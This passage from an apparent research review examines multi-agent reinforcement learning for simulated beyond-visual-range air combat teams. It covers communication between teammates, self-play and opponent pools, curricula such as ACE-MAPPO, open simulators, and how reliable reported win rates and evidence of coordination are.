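The second tactic that Liu and colleagues describe is a better candidate for emergence. In a replay against a rule-based team, the supporter flies straight ahead and draws fire while the leader attacks from the side. No label or reward specifies this manoeuvre. But each aircraft also earns an individual reward for pointing at the nearest enemy, so the supporter may have been acting as bait, or it may have been collecting that reward while the leader happened to take another route. Changing the leader's position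 and checking whether the supporter reacts would help distinguish the two explanations.

Other designs also hand-code some of the cooperation. In Kuroswiski and colleagues' pursuit problem, experts designed the converter to move an agent towards the prey and away from nearby teammates, because catching prey requires the agents to split up. The network still has to learn when to pursue and when to follow a teammate.

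### What teammates share

Cooperation depends on what each aircraft receives from the others, and this varies widely between studies.

| Information about or from teammates | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Li and colleagues' 19 observations |
| State of the nearest teammates, without messages | Selmonaj and colleagues' 2D commanders |
| Messages within a short radius | Kong and colleagues, 6,000 feet |
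| Intentions | Piao and colleagues; Toubman's communicating pairs |
| Summary of the whole team and the full state | DRG-MAPPO |

Scripted opponents could already share information in the early 2000s. Gorton and colleagues describe behaviour networks from that period in which simulated aircraft read and wrote messages on a common "blackboard".

An aircraft can know where its teammate is without knowing which enemy the teammate plans to attack. Sharing intentions can keep them from choosing the same target, but only with a rule about who gives way. Without one, two aircraft that both announce enemy A may both switch to enemy B. If the wingman always adjusts to the lead's announcement, one message is enough.

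The simulator determines much of this in advance. In *B-ACE* (Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro, 2024), an open simulator for BVR teams, communication always works and every aircraft has complete information about its allies. Pierron and Lahire add that teammates in B-ACE cannot share data about enemies. Each aircraft therefore has its partner's exact position but not its partner's radar detections, so the simulator leaves out one of the main advantages of having two radars.

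At the other end of the scale, aircraft using DRG-MAPPO may share more information than its designers intended. The equations give both the role policy and the command policy a summary of the global state and the team's average graph, although Liu and colleagues say that the aircraft act on local observations alone. If the system were built as written, the aircraft would need a continuous link to each other and a source for the full state during the fight. The 87% and 69.9% results would then apply to a team with much better information than a real one.

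### When links fail

Pierron and Lahire found that many air combat studies assume perfect or nearly perfect communication within the team, although real communication is subject to interference, gaps and deliberate radio silence. The algorithms have not been tested under these conditions, and several of the researchers recommend such tests. Most of the available evidence on imperfect communication comes from other kinds of teams.

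*Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that the performance of four robots, trained without message loss, declined gradually as they lost more of their messages. They coped because they planned only a short way ahead and revised the plan whenever new messages arrived. With 95% of messages missing, performance dropped, and in one illustrated case only one robot finished its task.

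Such percentages are little help in assessing jamming unless one also knows how long the gaps last. Suppose an aircraft sends a message every 0.4 seconds and each is lost independently. At a loss rate of 50%, the chance of losing all 25 messages in a given ten-second period is about 1 in 34 million. At 95% it is 28%. A jammer that blocks the link for ten seconds stops all 25 every time, and a teammate flying at 250 metres per second moves 2.5 km in the meantime. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) draws a similar distinction between delayed or outdated messages, which some existing remedies mainly address, and long, irregular gaps.

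One remedy is to train with unreliable communication links. *Task Graph Generation for Heterogeneous UAV Swarms in Partially Observable Adversarial Environments* randomly varies jamming strength and communication range in each episode, so that the drones don't learn to rely on one set of conditions. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests similar training for the loss of satellite positioning rather than messages. A mixed air and ground team won 97% of its missions with GPS and 68% when the ground units lost it. A team trained without GPS won 94%, so most of the drop came from lack of practice. In another scenario, the win rate fell from 93% to 70% and training without GPS did not improve it, so the missing information itself seems to have been the problem.

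Training without communication links can also make a team less cooperative. *UC-PSRO* (2026) trains simulated swarms while gradually cutting off more of their communication. The researchers suggest that this pushed the agents away from tight coordination and towards more decisive individual behaviour, which may have suited the task better. Such a team could keep its win rate under jamming because it already relied little on cooperation. Tests of air combat teams should therefore measure coordination as well as wins, such as by counting how often an aircraft still protects its partner.

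Two other approaches try to preserve cooperation. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) predicts the missing information from earlier messages. The prediction is likely to be least reliable when a teammate turns suddenly, which may be when its partner most needs the information. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) trains the team against a program that attacks its communication, so that the team depends less on a few critical channels. This is more useful for larger teams, because each aircraft in a pair has only one partner to communicate with.

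Attention handles absent aircraft well, but if the program removes a teammate from the list when its link fails, the network receives the same input as if that teammate had been shot down. The remaining aircraft may then abandon a partner that is still fighting. The input should distinguish between a lost aircraft and a silent one, and including the age of the last message would help the network weight that message.

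## Choosing opponents and ordering the training

Any team's network learns only from the opponents it meets in training. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Based and Data-Driven Integrating Design Methodology for Air Combat Strategy*, ran simulated 5v5 fights against 12 programs from the top 16 of a Chinese national competition. Each side had one crewed and four uncrewed aircraft, with complete information about the situation. The researchers trained a separate policy against each of several opponents. Two of these opponents were similarly strong, but the policy trained against one reached a reward of about 100, while the policy trained against the other reached only 50, because the first opponent had an obvious weakness to exploit. The learner's own weaknesses can also survive such training, because it isn't penalized for a weakness that the opponent never attacks.

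### How self-play can go in circles

In plain self-play, an agent trains against the latest version of itself, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program did in 1959, according to *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) applies this to duels by regularly replacing the opponent with a copy of the learner. One such agent was tested against only one opponent, an agent trained without self-play. It won 726 of their 1,000 duels, lost 99 and tied 175.

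Training each new version of a player only to beat the previous one can lead in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the first version always chooses rock, the second learns to choose paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. The fourth version is identical to the first, even though each version wins every game against the one before.

Fictitious play instead looks for the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. The table shows ten versions of each player, with R, P and S standing for rock, paper and scissors. When two replies are equally good, the fictitious player picks the one it did not choose last.

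| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | R | P | S | R | P | S | R | P | S | R |
| Fictitious play | R | P | P | S | S | S | R | R | R | P |

Picking one of the ten fictitious-play versions at random before each game means playing rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The best counter is to always play paper, which wins 40% of games and loses 30%. Against the latest self-play version, always playing paper wins every game. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fictitious Cross-Play* that the average policy of fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, which here means playing each move a third of the time. The guarantee does not extend to the latest version. Version 10 always plays paper, so an opponent who always plays scissors beats it every time.

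Air combat teams seem to beat one another in similar cycles. Feng and colleagues had the competition teams fight each other and concluded that there is probably no perfect strategy, because teams with different styles can counter one another.

### Pools of past opponents

Researchers approximate fictitious play with neural networks by saving copies of the learner and drawing its opponents from them. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) applies this method to one-on-one combat. Its pool of opponents starts with an aircraft that flies straight and level, and training ends when a new policy is hardly better than those already in the pool.

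If every copy is equally likely, the learner spends much of its time on opponents that are too weak or too strong to teach it anything, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Prioritized fictitious self-play therefore favours opponents that still beat the learner. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, draw opponent $i$ from a pool of $K$ with probability

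$$p_i = 0.9\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j} + \frac{0.1}{K}$$

where $f_i$ is the learner's recent failure rate against that opponent. If the learner fails 10%, 30% and 60% of the time against three opponents, it meets them in about 12%, 30% and 57% of fights. The second term keeps even a fully beaten opponent in use, so that the learner does not forget how to beat it.

Feng and colleagues use a gentler rule, choosing each opponent with probability proportional to $e^{-w}$, where $w$ is the learning team's win rate against it. An opponent that always wins is only 2.7 times as likely to appear as one that always loses. With six opponents in the pool, the learning team won more than 70% of its fights after about 5,000 training fights, but with 11 or 12 it needed about 50,000 to pass 60%.

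The final policy averaged 78% across the 12 opponents, compared with 62% for a handwritten program it had first learned to imitate. Its results against individual opponents ranged from 21% to 100%, and it did worse than the handwritten program against four of them. It had trained against all 12, so the 78% does not show how it would do against an unfamiliar team.

A learner's past copies may all share its habits, so league play adds opponents from other sources. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner faces its past copies 75% of the time and otherwise one of 20 fixed policies. Four of these were trained only for fast laps and race aggressively. The other 16 come from four agents that learned separately, taken at various stages of their training. The last training level in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical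 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a smaller league built from the program's own attack, engage and defend policies.

Training can also reward variety directly. For dogfights, *Augmenting the Robustness of Tactical Maneuver Decision-Making* (2025) trains a population of agents with a reward term that keeps their policies from becoming identical. One primary agent ignores this term to focus on winning, while the others serve as its varied opponents. The paper reports much more robust policies.

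Training against a pool of past opponents does not always give better results. Tang and colleagues compared plain, fictitious and prioritized self-play in duels between small quadrotors, in which a pursuer tries to keep an evader in view. With the same amount of training, plain self-play had the best average results in both roles against a range of learned opponents. It also showed signs of forgetting. After 10,000 updates, pursuers kept an evader from the same stage of training in view about 72% of the time. By the end of training, they kept that same evader in view only 48% of the time. The comparison used only two training runs per method, so the ranking is tentative. A pool may help only when training lasts long enough for forgetting to do more harm than the time spent on old opponents.

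### Why a pool does not teach teamwork

Varied opponents do not solve the problem of risky cooperation. Xu and colleagues construct a team game that shows why. Translated into flying, with four aircraft on each side and payoffs chosen for illustration, each aircraft either keeps to a joint plan or attacks alone:

- If both teams have at least one lone attacker, the team with more of them wins by the difference.
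- If all four members of one team keep to the plan, they beat a team of four lone attackers by 1 point. They beat a mixed team by 0.1 points for each lone attacker.
- If both teams keep entirely to the plan, the result is 0.

The joint plan never loses, but when every aircraft chooses at random between following it and attacking alone, an aircraft's three teammates all follow it only one time in eight. Attacking alone then averages 0.32 points and following the plan averages −0.32, so training makes lone attacks more common. Once all eight aircraft attack alone, a single aircraft that returns to the plan lowers its team's score by a point, although the score would rise by a point if all four teammates returned together.

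The bad habit does not show up in the win rate, because the opponents share it and the fights end even. Xu and colleagues prove that many self-play methods, including fictitious self-play, cannot reach the better equilibrium from such a start. The probability that a random start leads to this failure approaches 1 as teams grow.

One remedy is to treat the whole team as a single player. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeatedly train a new team against a mixture of frozen earlier teams. Since the opponents do not change during a round, each round is a purely cooperative problem. However, to avoid carrying over old behavior, each new team has to be trained from scratch, which takes a lot of computation.

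Fictitious cross-play combines this approach with self-play. The main team trains against itself, its past versions and a set of "counter" teams. The counter teams train to beat the main team's past versions. If all members of the main team attack alone, a counter team can discover the joint plan that beats them and force the main team to change. In a simulated 11-a-side football game, the method won over 94% of its matches against existing programs. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) have since published a generalized version.

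In *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2024), each agent responds to its teammates' last actions and its beliefs about the other teams, but is slow to change its own action. This should make it less likely that two aircraft pursuing the same target both switch targets at once.

*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides et al., 2025) proves that finding an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy is PPAD-complete, even in symmetric 3v3 games. Computer scientists generally believe that PPAD-complete problems have no efficient general solution, so no method is likely to find such an equilibrium efficiently in every case. This matters for air combat because many programs use one shared network for the whole team.

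### Curricula for teams

Automatic curricula select tasks of moderate difficulty, according to *A Dual Curriculum Learning Framework for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Diverse Environments* (2023). If a team always loses or always wins, the critic soon predicts that result whatever the team does, and the result no longer helps distinguish good actions from bad ones.

Designers can start a team with an advantage and gradually take it away. In *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation* (2022), a swarm began in an easy layout with many more members than its opponent. The researchers then added three harder scenarios one at a time while reducing the swarm towards the opponent's size. The swarm performed worse when it was given all the scenarios at once. This result supports increasing the difficulty gradually, but it does not isolate the effect of the numerical advantage,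 because the layouts changed too.

Other curricula add aircraft. Kong and colleagues add opponents in stages, while Huang, Long and Cheng (2026) go from one learning aircraft to several in close combat. They first train a single aircraft against progressively stronger opponents. The team then starts from that aircraft's network, with most layers frozen at first and unfrozen in a set order. This should protect the learned flying skills during the unstable early stage of team training. Finally, the team trains against a fixed-size pool of its past versions, in which each new copy replaces the oldest.

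Huang and colleagues report better results than other methods with the same training budget, including against opponents not used in training. Their results suggest that starting with duels can help train teams that fight at close range, but the comparison alone does not show how much the single-aircraft stage contributed.

The third option is to strengthen the opponents, as Selmonaj and colleagues did in the 2D study. Their fight policy first faced stationary targets, then aircraft that moved and fired at random, then scripted ones that attacked the nearest aircraft, then a copy of the policy learned against the scripted ones, and finally a mixture of policies. Skipping the easy levels hurt the fight policy. The levels were fixed in advance, so the difficulty did not adjust to how quickly the team was learning.

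### ACE-MAPPO step by step

Li and colleagues designed ACE-MAPPO to adjust the difficulty automatically. The name stands for adversarial curriculum and evolutionary-enhanced MAPPO. The evolutionary part is meant to help when MAPPO's small updates leave a team stuck with a mediocre tactic. It works on the network that both aircraft share:

1. The team trains with a version of MAPPO against an opponent from the pool. At first, the pool contains only a rule-based expert program.
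2. Every 20 episodes, the program makes five altered copies of the network. It adds random noise to the weights and also shifts them towards more varied actions.
3. The five copies and the current policy each fly ten fights against opponents from the pool. Their score is the team's average total reward.
4. If the best copy beats the current policy by more than 5 points, the current policy moves part of the way towards it.
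5. The policy then fights the rule-based program. If it wins more than half of these fights, a copy joins the pool and the curriculum becomes slightly harder.

The partial move in step 4 is

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta + \tau\,\theta_{\text{best}}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, a weight of 0.40 in the current network and 0.60 in the best copy becomes 0.42. The share $\tau$ shrinks during training. Moving the weights only part of the way toward the best copy is prudent because the average score over ten fights is noisy. A win gives an aircraft 300 points before discounting, so one lucky fight can change the average by far more than 5 points.

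MAPPO normally discards its data after each update, so the team learns only briefly from a rare success. ACE-MAPPO stores whole trajectories and replays the most valuable ones more often. A trajectory gets priority if the critic's estimates were far off, the reward was unusually high, or the trajectory came from the best altered copy. The program corrects for the uneven sampling, but old trajectories still show how teammates behaved under earlier policies. Li and colleagues describe the result as only approximately on-policy, meaning that not all the data come from the current policy.

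To choose opponents, the program measures the difficulty $D_j$ of each one by its win rate against the rule-based program. The probability of drawing it is

$$p_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(D_j-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The target difficulty $\mu$ rises by 0.01 each time the learner passes the test in step 5, up to 0.8. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, an opponent of difficulty 0.7 is about 14% as likely to appear as one of difficulty 0.5. The pool holds 50 opponents, and when it is full, the program first removes those furthest from the learner's level.

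A single number is a questionable measure of an opponent's difficulty if tactics beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the rule-based program always played rock, paper would be rated the most difficult opponent and scissors the least, yet a learner that plays paper needs practice against scissors. Removing opponents that seem too easy could therefore bring back the forgetting that a pool of opponents is supposed to prevent.

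### What the ACE-MAPPO experiments show

Li and colleagues tested the method in 2v2 BVR fights over an area of 200 by 100 km. Each aircraft carried four missiles, and a fight lasted at most 15 minutes. A team won by destroying both opponents or by having more survivors when time ran out.

The win rate over the latest 100 episodes settled at around 0.9 after about 1,000 of the 2,500 training episodes. This is high for a curriculum meant to provide opponents near the learner's level, since a team should win only about half of its fights against equals. The upper limit on difficulty may be one reason.

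The trained policy then fought 1,000 engagements against each of four alternatives from random starting positions. Li and colleagues report a significant advantage over MAPPO, a version of MAPPO with memory (RMAPPO) and the evolutionary method EMARL, and an overwhelming one over independent PPO. With so many engagements, a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance within the test, but another training run could give a different result.

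All the alternatives had trained against the same curriculum of opponents, which makes the comparison fairer but means the results support the evolutionary search and the replay rather than the curriculum. The search also adds fights that a count of training episodes can leave out. It tests six policies in ten fights each, or 60 fights, for every 20 training episodes, so ACE-MAPPO flies about four times as many fights as plain MAPPO in the same number of episodes. Li and colleagues do not mention giving MAPPO extra fights to compensate.

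The ablation shows why a training win rate can mislead. Without the evolutionary search, learning started slowly; without the replay, the win rate rose more slowly. But the version without the curriculum, which trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty, also reached a high win rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a single strategy. This is plausible and fits Feng and colleagues' results with single opponents, but Li and colleagues did not test that version against unfamiliar teams. Having it fight the full version 1,000 times would have been a simple check.

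### Two related methods

Wang, Gao and Xie's *An evolutionary multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm for multi-UAV air combat* (2024) had already combined evolution with team learning. According to Li and colleagues, such studies often connect the two only loosely. Their ACE-MAPPO connects them more closely, because the best altered copy contributes both its weights and its recorded fights to ordinary training. However, the evolutionary method they compare it with, EMARL, comes from research on flocking, so they have not shown that the closer connection beats Wang and colleagues' algorithm.

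The second approach, from Zhang, Liang and colleagues' *Enhancing Neural Fictitious Self-Play for Symmetric Team Games* (2025), trains a team first with scripts and then with fictitious self-play. Li and colleagues object that it cannot adjust the difficulty to the team's progress and may overfit to one stage, but they did not include it in their comparison either. Comparing it with an adaptive curriculum would be a useful test of whether the curriculum is worth its extra complexity.

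### Unfamiliar teammates, unequal teams and adaptive opponents

These methods vary the opponents much more than the teammates. In ACE-MAPPO, both aircraft always use the same network, so each flies only with a copy of itself. The network may learn arbitrary conventions that no other partner shares.

*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists several names under which researchers outside air combat study this problem. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with partners the agent did not train with. In zero-shot coordination, separately trained agents must work together without practice, while few-shot teamwork allows them a little. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this work still does not fit most real applications. Air combat researchers could start with cross-play between teammates from different training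 runs, then train each aircraft with a pool of partners as well as a pool of opponents.

Self-play is difficult with unequal teams because an aircraft cannot simply fight a copy of itself if the sides have different equipment or goals. *Learning Multi-Pursuit Evasion for Safe Targeted Navigation of Drones* (2023) notes that using copies as opponents requires both sides to have symmetric observations and rewards. Designers can train a separate policy for each side, as Tang and colleagues did for the pursuer and the evader, but they then need two pools of opponents. In the 5v5 fights, both sides had the same mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

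Differences within a team also matter. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) considers teams whose members have different roles and can agree on a joint strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during the game. For example, two aircraft could use a shared coin flip before a fight to choose their plan. Even a good approximation of the best joint strategy can take too long to compute.

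A league contains many opponents, but each usually follows a frozen policy throughout the fight. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025), a team won 80% of its 10v10 fights against opponents that chose to attack, engage or defend with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, regardless of the other team's tactics. A human pilot might notice after one pass that a supporter always acts as bait, and ignore that aircraft on the next.

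A team could respond to changes in its opponent's tactics by working out those tactics during the fight. Feng and colleagues write that existing methods for modelling opponents suit only small air combat scenarios. One test would be to have a red team switch from one learned tactic to another halfway through a fight, and to compare blue's win rate with its win rates when red uses only one of them.

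## Simulators and what the reported win rates show

Other researchers can make little use of a test in which red changes its tactics halfway through a fight unless they can run the same fight themselves, and for years most could not. According to Kuroswiski and colleagues, many groups adapted simulators that armed forces or manufacturers had built for pilot training. Outsiders rarely have access to these simulators, and those built for real-time exercises can be too slow for learning programs.

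### From WUKONG to BVR Sim

WUKONG is the closed simulator that appears most often in Pierron and Lahire's survey. The survey's table lists it for four of its 22 works, and the text adds a fifth, which the table lists under a custom simulator. Researchers led by Haiyin Piao used WUKONG to train duelling agents from scratch with self-play for *Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Tactics Auto-Generation by Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Other researchers later used it for team combat.

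The Light Aircraft Game (LAG), an open simulator for close combat, followed in 2022. It has three groups of tasks (Cao, 2025). In the first, a network learns basic flying. In the second and third, which are 1v1 and 2v2 fights, a second network chooses the heading, altitude and speed for the first network to fly.

Two open simulators for BVR combat came out in 2024. BVR Gym has detailed flight physics but is for duels. It fires missiles automatically, so the policy only controls manoeuvres. B-ACE is for teams, and Kuroswiski and colleagues simplified the flying to keep the focus on tactics. Its aircraft always use full thrust and never run out of fuel. Its radar is more restrictive than BVR Gym's, detecting enemies only within about 93 km and a 60-degree field of view.

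Sun and Tan released BVR Sim in August 2026. Each aircraft can have its own flight model, radar and weapons, so an F-15, an F-16 and an F-22 can fly on the same team.

| Simulator | Open | Flight physics | Information about enemies | Team sizes in experiments | Mixed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WUKONG (2020) | No | Own model, unpublished | Positions known; radar for lock-on and missile guidance | Duels and teams | Unknown |
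| LAG (2022) | Yes | JSBSim | No radar model | 1v1 and 2v2 | No |
| BVR Gym (2024) | Yes | JSBSim | Positions known; no missile track after launch | 1v1 | No |
| B-ACE (2024) | Yes | Simplified, in a game engine | Only inside the radar's field of view | 2v2 | No |
| BVR Sim (2026) | Yes | JSBSim | Radar tracks, depending on aircraft type | Learning in 1v1 and 2v2, speed tests up to 10v10 | Yes |

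The entries on mixed aircraft for the four open simulators come from Sun and Tan. They marked a feature as missing if they found no documented or direct support for it. They also chose the ten features they compared, all of which BVR Sim has.

### What larger teams cost

BVR Sim comes in two versions, one in Python that is easy to change and one in C++ that runs faster. Sun and Tan timed both on a 16-core desktop, with scripted opponents and no learning. Each step advances all the aircraft together by 0.4 seconds of combat.

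| Team size | Python, steps per second | C++, steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1v1 | 96 ± 8 | 261 ± 3 |
| 2v2 | 51 ± 8 | 144 ± 5 |
| 4v4 | 22 ± 3 | 88 ± 17 |
| 6v6 | 13 ± 1 | 51 ± 12 |
| 8v8 | 10 ± 1 | 42 ± 12 |
| 10v10 | 8 ± 2 | 55 ± 39 |

In Python, the time per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of aircraft. Ten times as many aircraft make the simulation about 11 times slower. The C++ version slows down less, but its 10v10 figure is unreliable. It averages only three measurements, which differed widely, and it shows 20 aircraft running faster than 16 for no obvious reason. Sun and Tan note that speed also depends on what happens in a fight, because every missile is another object to simulate.

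Sun and Tan's 2v2 training runs lasted about 22.5 million steps. At the measured speeds, a single copy of the C++ version needs almost two days to simulate that many steps, and the Python version needs five. In 10v10, the same number of steps would take about five days in C++ and a month in Python. Researchers can shorten this by running many copies at once, but updating the networks adds time, and larger teams may need more steps to learn.

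Long training times limit the size of the teams and can also weaken the evidence, because long runs are harder to repeat. Dantas and colleagues trained four algorithms five times each in two versions of their task. Each of these 40 runs took three to seven hours, for a total of about 196 hours. Pope and colleagues needed up to a month to train one low-level policy, so five such runs could have taken five months on the same machine.

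### What the tests in BVR Sim show

Sun and Tan trained one 2v2 team with MAPPO and another with heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO). Rewards rose in both runs, which they treat only as a check that the simulator works with standard learning programs. They ran each algorithm once, with different random seeds, and did not test the trained policies separately, so they do not rank the algorithms. They also state that the reward curves are not evidence of learned coordination.

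They did measure win rates in another experiment, which tested whether a policy can move from one type of aircraft to another. The policy, trained only on the F-16, fought duels against a fixed rule-based opponent. It chose headings, altitudes and speeds, and a conventional controller flew the aircraft.

| Aircraft | Win rate with its own controller settings | Win rate with the F-16's settings |
|---|---|---|
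| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

The same policy won between 22% and 80% of its fights, depending on which aircraft it flew. With unsuitable controller settings, it never won in the F-22. A low win rate can therefore reflect the aircraft or its controller as much as the tactics. The F-16 row is a useful check because both of its figures come from the same settings, and they differ by only 0.3 points over 960 fights each.

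The experiment does not show whether a team of different aircraft can learn to work together. BVR Sim includes ready-made 5v5 scenarios with mixed teams, but Sun and Tan leave learning in them to future work.

### What a win rate depends on

A team's win rate depends most on its opponent. Kuroswiski and colleagues developed a set of rule-based opponents for B-ACE by repeatedly keeping and varying the most successful ones. The best-scoring one destroyed its enemies in 74% of engagements and was hit in 30%. Another destroyed them in 35% and was hit in 8%. A learned team could do well against the aggressive opponent and badly against the cautious one, or the reverse, so its win rate against one is a poor guide to its win rate against the other. B-ACE also includes an opponent called Duck, which flies steadily towards its goal and never reacts.

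Most of the studies that Gorton and colleagues reviewed vary the starting positions or speeds from fight to fight, and some also vary the number of aircraft. The range of starting conditions differs between studies. Dantas and colleagues, for example, always start the teams head-on at the same altitude, between 37 and 111 km apart. A policy that does well from these positions may still be unable to recover from a surprise attack from behind.

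The rules for ending a fight also affect what a win rate means. Dantas and colleagues end each fight as soon as any aircraft is lost, so their agents never have to fight with a reduced team. In B-ACE's defensive mission, a team can succeed without hitting any enemy aircraft if it keeps them away from a position until time runs out.

How draws are counted can change a win rate considerably. If a team wins 60 fights, draws 30 and loses 10, its win rate is 60% if draws count as failures, 75% if each counts as half a win, and 86% if they are left out. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both declare a draw when the teams have equally many survivors at the end, but neither group explains how draws enter the win rate. Liu and colleagues report that each policy won about half of its fights against a copy of itself, which suggests that draws were rare or did not count as failures. But with 200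 fights per pairing, chance alone can move such a result by seven points, enough to hide the effect of a 10% draw rate.

Some studies report only rewards, which are even harder to interpret. In one of Cao's missile tasks, the reward of agents trained with HAPPO rose from 25 to 1,090 between two checkpoints. A kill earns 200 points, so two kills would account for only 400, and much of the rest presumably came from rewards for good positions. Cao also writes that a second algorithm, HASAC, did better throughout the unarmed tasks, but in one of them HAPPO finished with a slightly higher reward (31.6 versus 30.2) after training for more than twice as many steps.

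### How precise is 87%?

Even when all the rules are clear, a win rate from a limited number of fights is only an estimate. If the fights are independent and a team wins a share $p$ of $n$ fights, the usual 95% margin is approximately

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a win rate of 87%, this gives:

| Fights | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.6 points | 80% to 94% |
| 1,000 | ±2.1 points | 85% to 89% |

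Comparing two teams requires more fights than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. If one team wins 87 of 100 fights and another wins 80 of 100 against the same opponent, the difference is 7 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The second team could be just as good. With 1,000 fights each, the margin falls to about 3 points, and the same difference would be convincing.

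This calculation applies to one finished policy. DRG-MAPPO's 87% and ACE-MAPPO's 90% both come from training, while the policies were still changing, so the calculation does not strictly apply to either.

It also leaves out the variation between training runs. A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, including the network's initial weights and the actions it tries. With a different seed, the same method can produce a much better or worse team. Suppose five runs of one method produce teams that win 87%, 91%, 78%, 84% and 70% of their fights. The average is 82%, but with only five runs its 95% margin is about ±10 points. Flying a million test fights with each team would hardly reduce this margin, because the uncertainty comes from training.

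A researcher who reported only the second run would give a win rate of 91%, with a margin of error of less than two points over 1,000 fights. That margin would be correct for the team from that run but would mislead readers about the method. Dantas and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the average and spread of five runs. Liu and colleagues do not mention repeated runs.

### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

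ACE-MAPPO's 90% win rate and DRG-MAPPO's 87% measure different things, although the two papers share authors and have unusually similar setups. Both describe 2v2 BVR fights over an area of the same size, with the same starting altitude, speed and number of missiles. But ACE-MAPPO faced a changing pool of opponents during training, so its rate depends on how hard the curriculum was at the time. The time limits also differ, as do the boundary rules. An aircraft that hits the boundary counts as destroyed in the ACE-MAPPO paper, whereas leaving the area ends the whole fight in the DRG-MAPPO paper.

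A direct comparison would have the two teams fight each other. Liu and colleagues cite ACE-MAPPO but did not include it in their tournament. An informative comparison would also need many other opponents, because tactic A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, and several training runs of each method.

For most other pairs of papers, even this is impossible. Dantas and colleagues write that they could not compare their agents directly with earlier ones because those ran on different, mostly closed simulators. They have published the code that connects learning programs to their own simulator, but Kuroswiski and colleagues list the simulator itself as closed. Only 6 of the 22 works in Pierron and Lahire's table have open code. Of the 10 works that involve several agents, 4 have open code, and 2 of those come from the group that built B-ACE.

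Open code does not guarantee that others can repeat a result. Sun and Tan marked the exact version of BVR Sim that goes with their paper and published their timing data, but they could recover only the totals of the aircraft-transfer experiment, not the individual fights. They also warn that the simulator's Python and C++ versions may produce different flight paths. A policy trained in one could therefore score differently in the other.

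A shared simulator helps researchers compare results only if they also agree on the test. Kuroswiski and colleagues say that a lack of common standards makes fair comparison difficult throughout multi-agent learning. A useful standard for air combat would fix the opponents, the starting positions and the treatment of draws. It should also hold back some opponents until the final test, so that nobody trains against all of them.

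### Separating coordination from individual skill

A high team win rate does not show that a team cooperates. Suppose two equal pairs meet, each aircraft fights its own duel, and any survivors on opposite sides then fight each other. If a blue aircraft wins any duel with probability $p$, blue wins the whole fight with probability

$$W = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,p = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The first term covers fights in which both blue aircraft win their duels. The second covers fights in which one wins, the other loses, and the blue survivor then beats the red one. With $p = 0.70$, blue wins 78% of the 2v2 fights without any coordination. A win rate of 87% requires only $p \approx 0.77$. Real fights do not split into separate duels like this, but the example shows why researchers should report how the same policies do in duels. LAG offers both 1v1 and 2v2 tasks, so researchers could use it to make this comparison.

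Much of the evidence for coordination so far comes from watching fights. Brazilian fighter pilots reviewed recordings of Dantas and colleagues' agents and recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and adaptive targeting from their own training. The researchers conclude that cooperation emerged from a reward for the whole team. However, that reward is the sum of separate scores for each pair of opposing aircraft. If a blue aircraft points straight at a red one that is pointing 120 degrees away from it, the pair scores 120/180, or 0.67, wherever the other blue aircraft is. A partner's actions affect this score only through red's reactions. Two aircraft that each position themselves well on their own might therefore look coordinated. A stricter test would mix in recordings of aircraft that had never trained together and ask the pilots to identify the teams that had.

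Swapping teammates is another way to test this, and it follows from the cross-play that Garrido-Merchán recommends. Take a lead and a wingman from training run A and another pair from run B, and have all four combinations fight the same opponents. If $W_{AB}$ is the win rate of A's lead with B's wingman, the benefit of having trained together is

$$C = \frac{W_{AA} + W_{BB}}{2} - \frac{W_{AB} + W_{BA}}{2}$$

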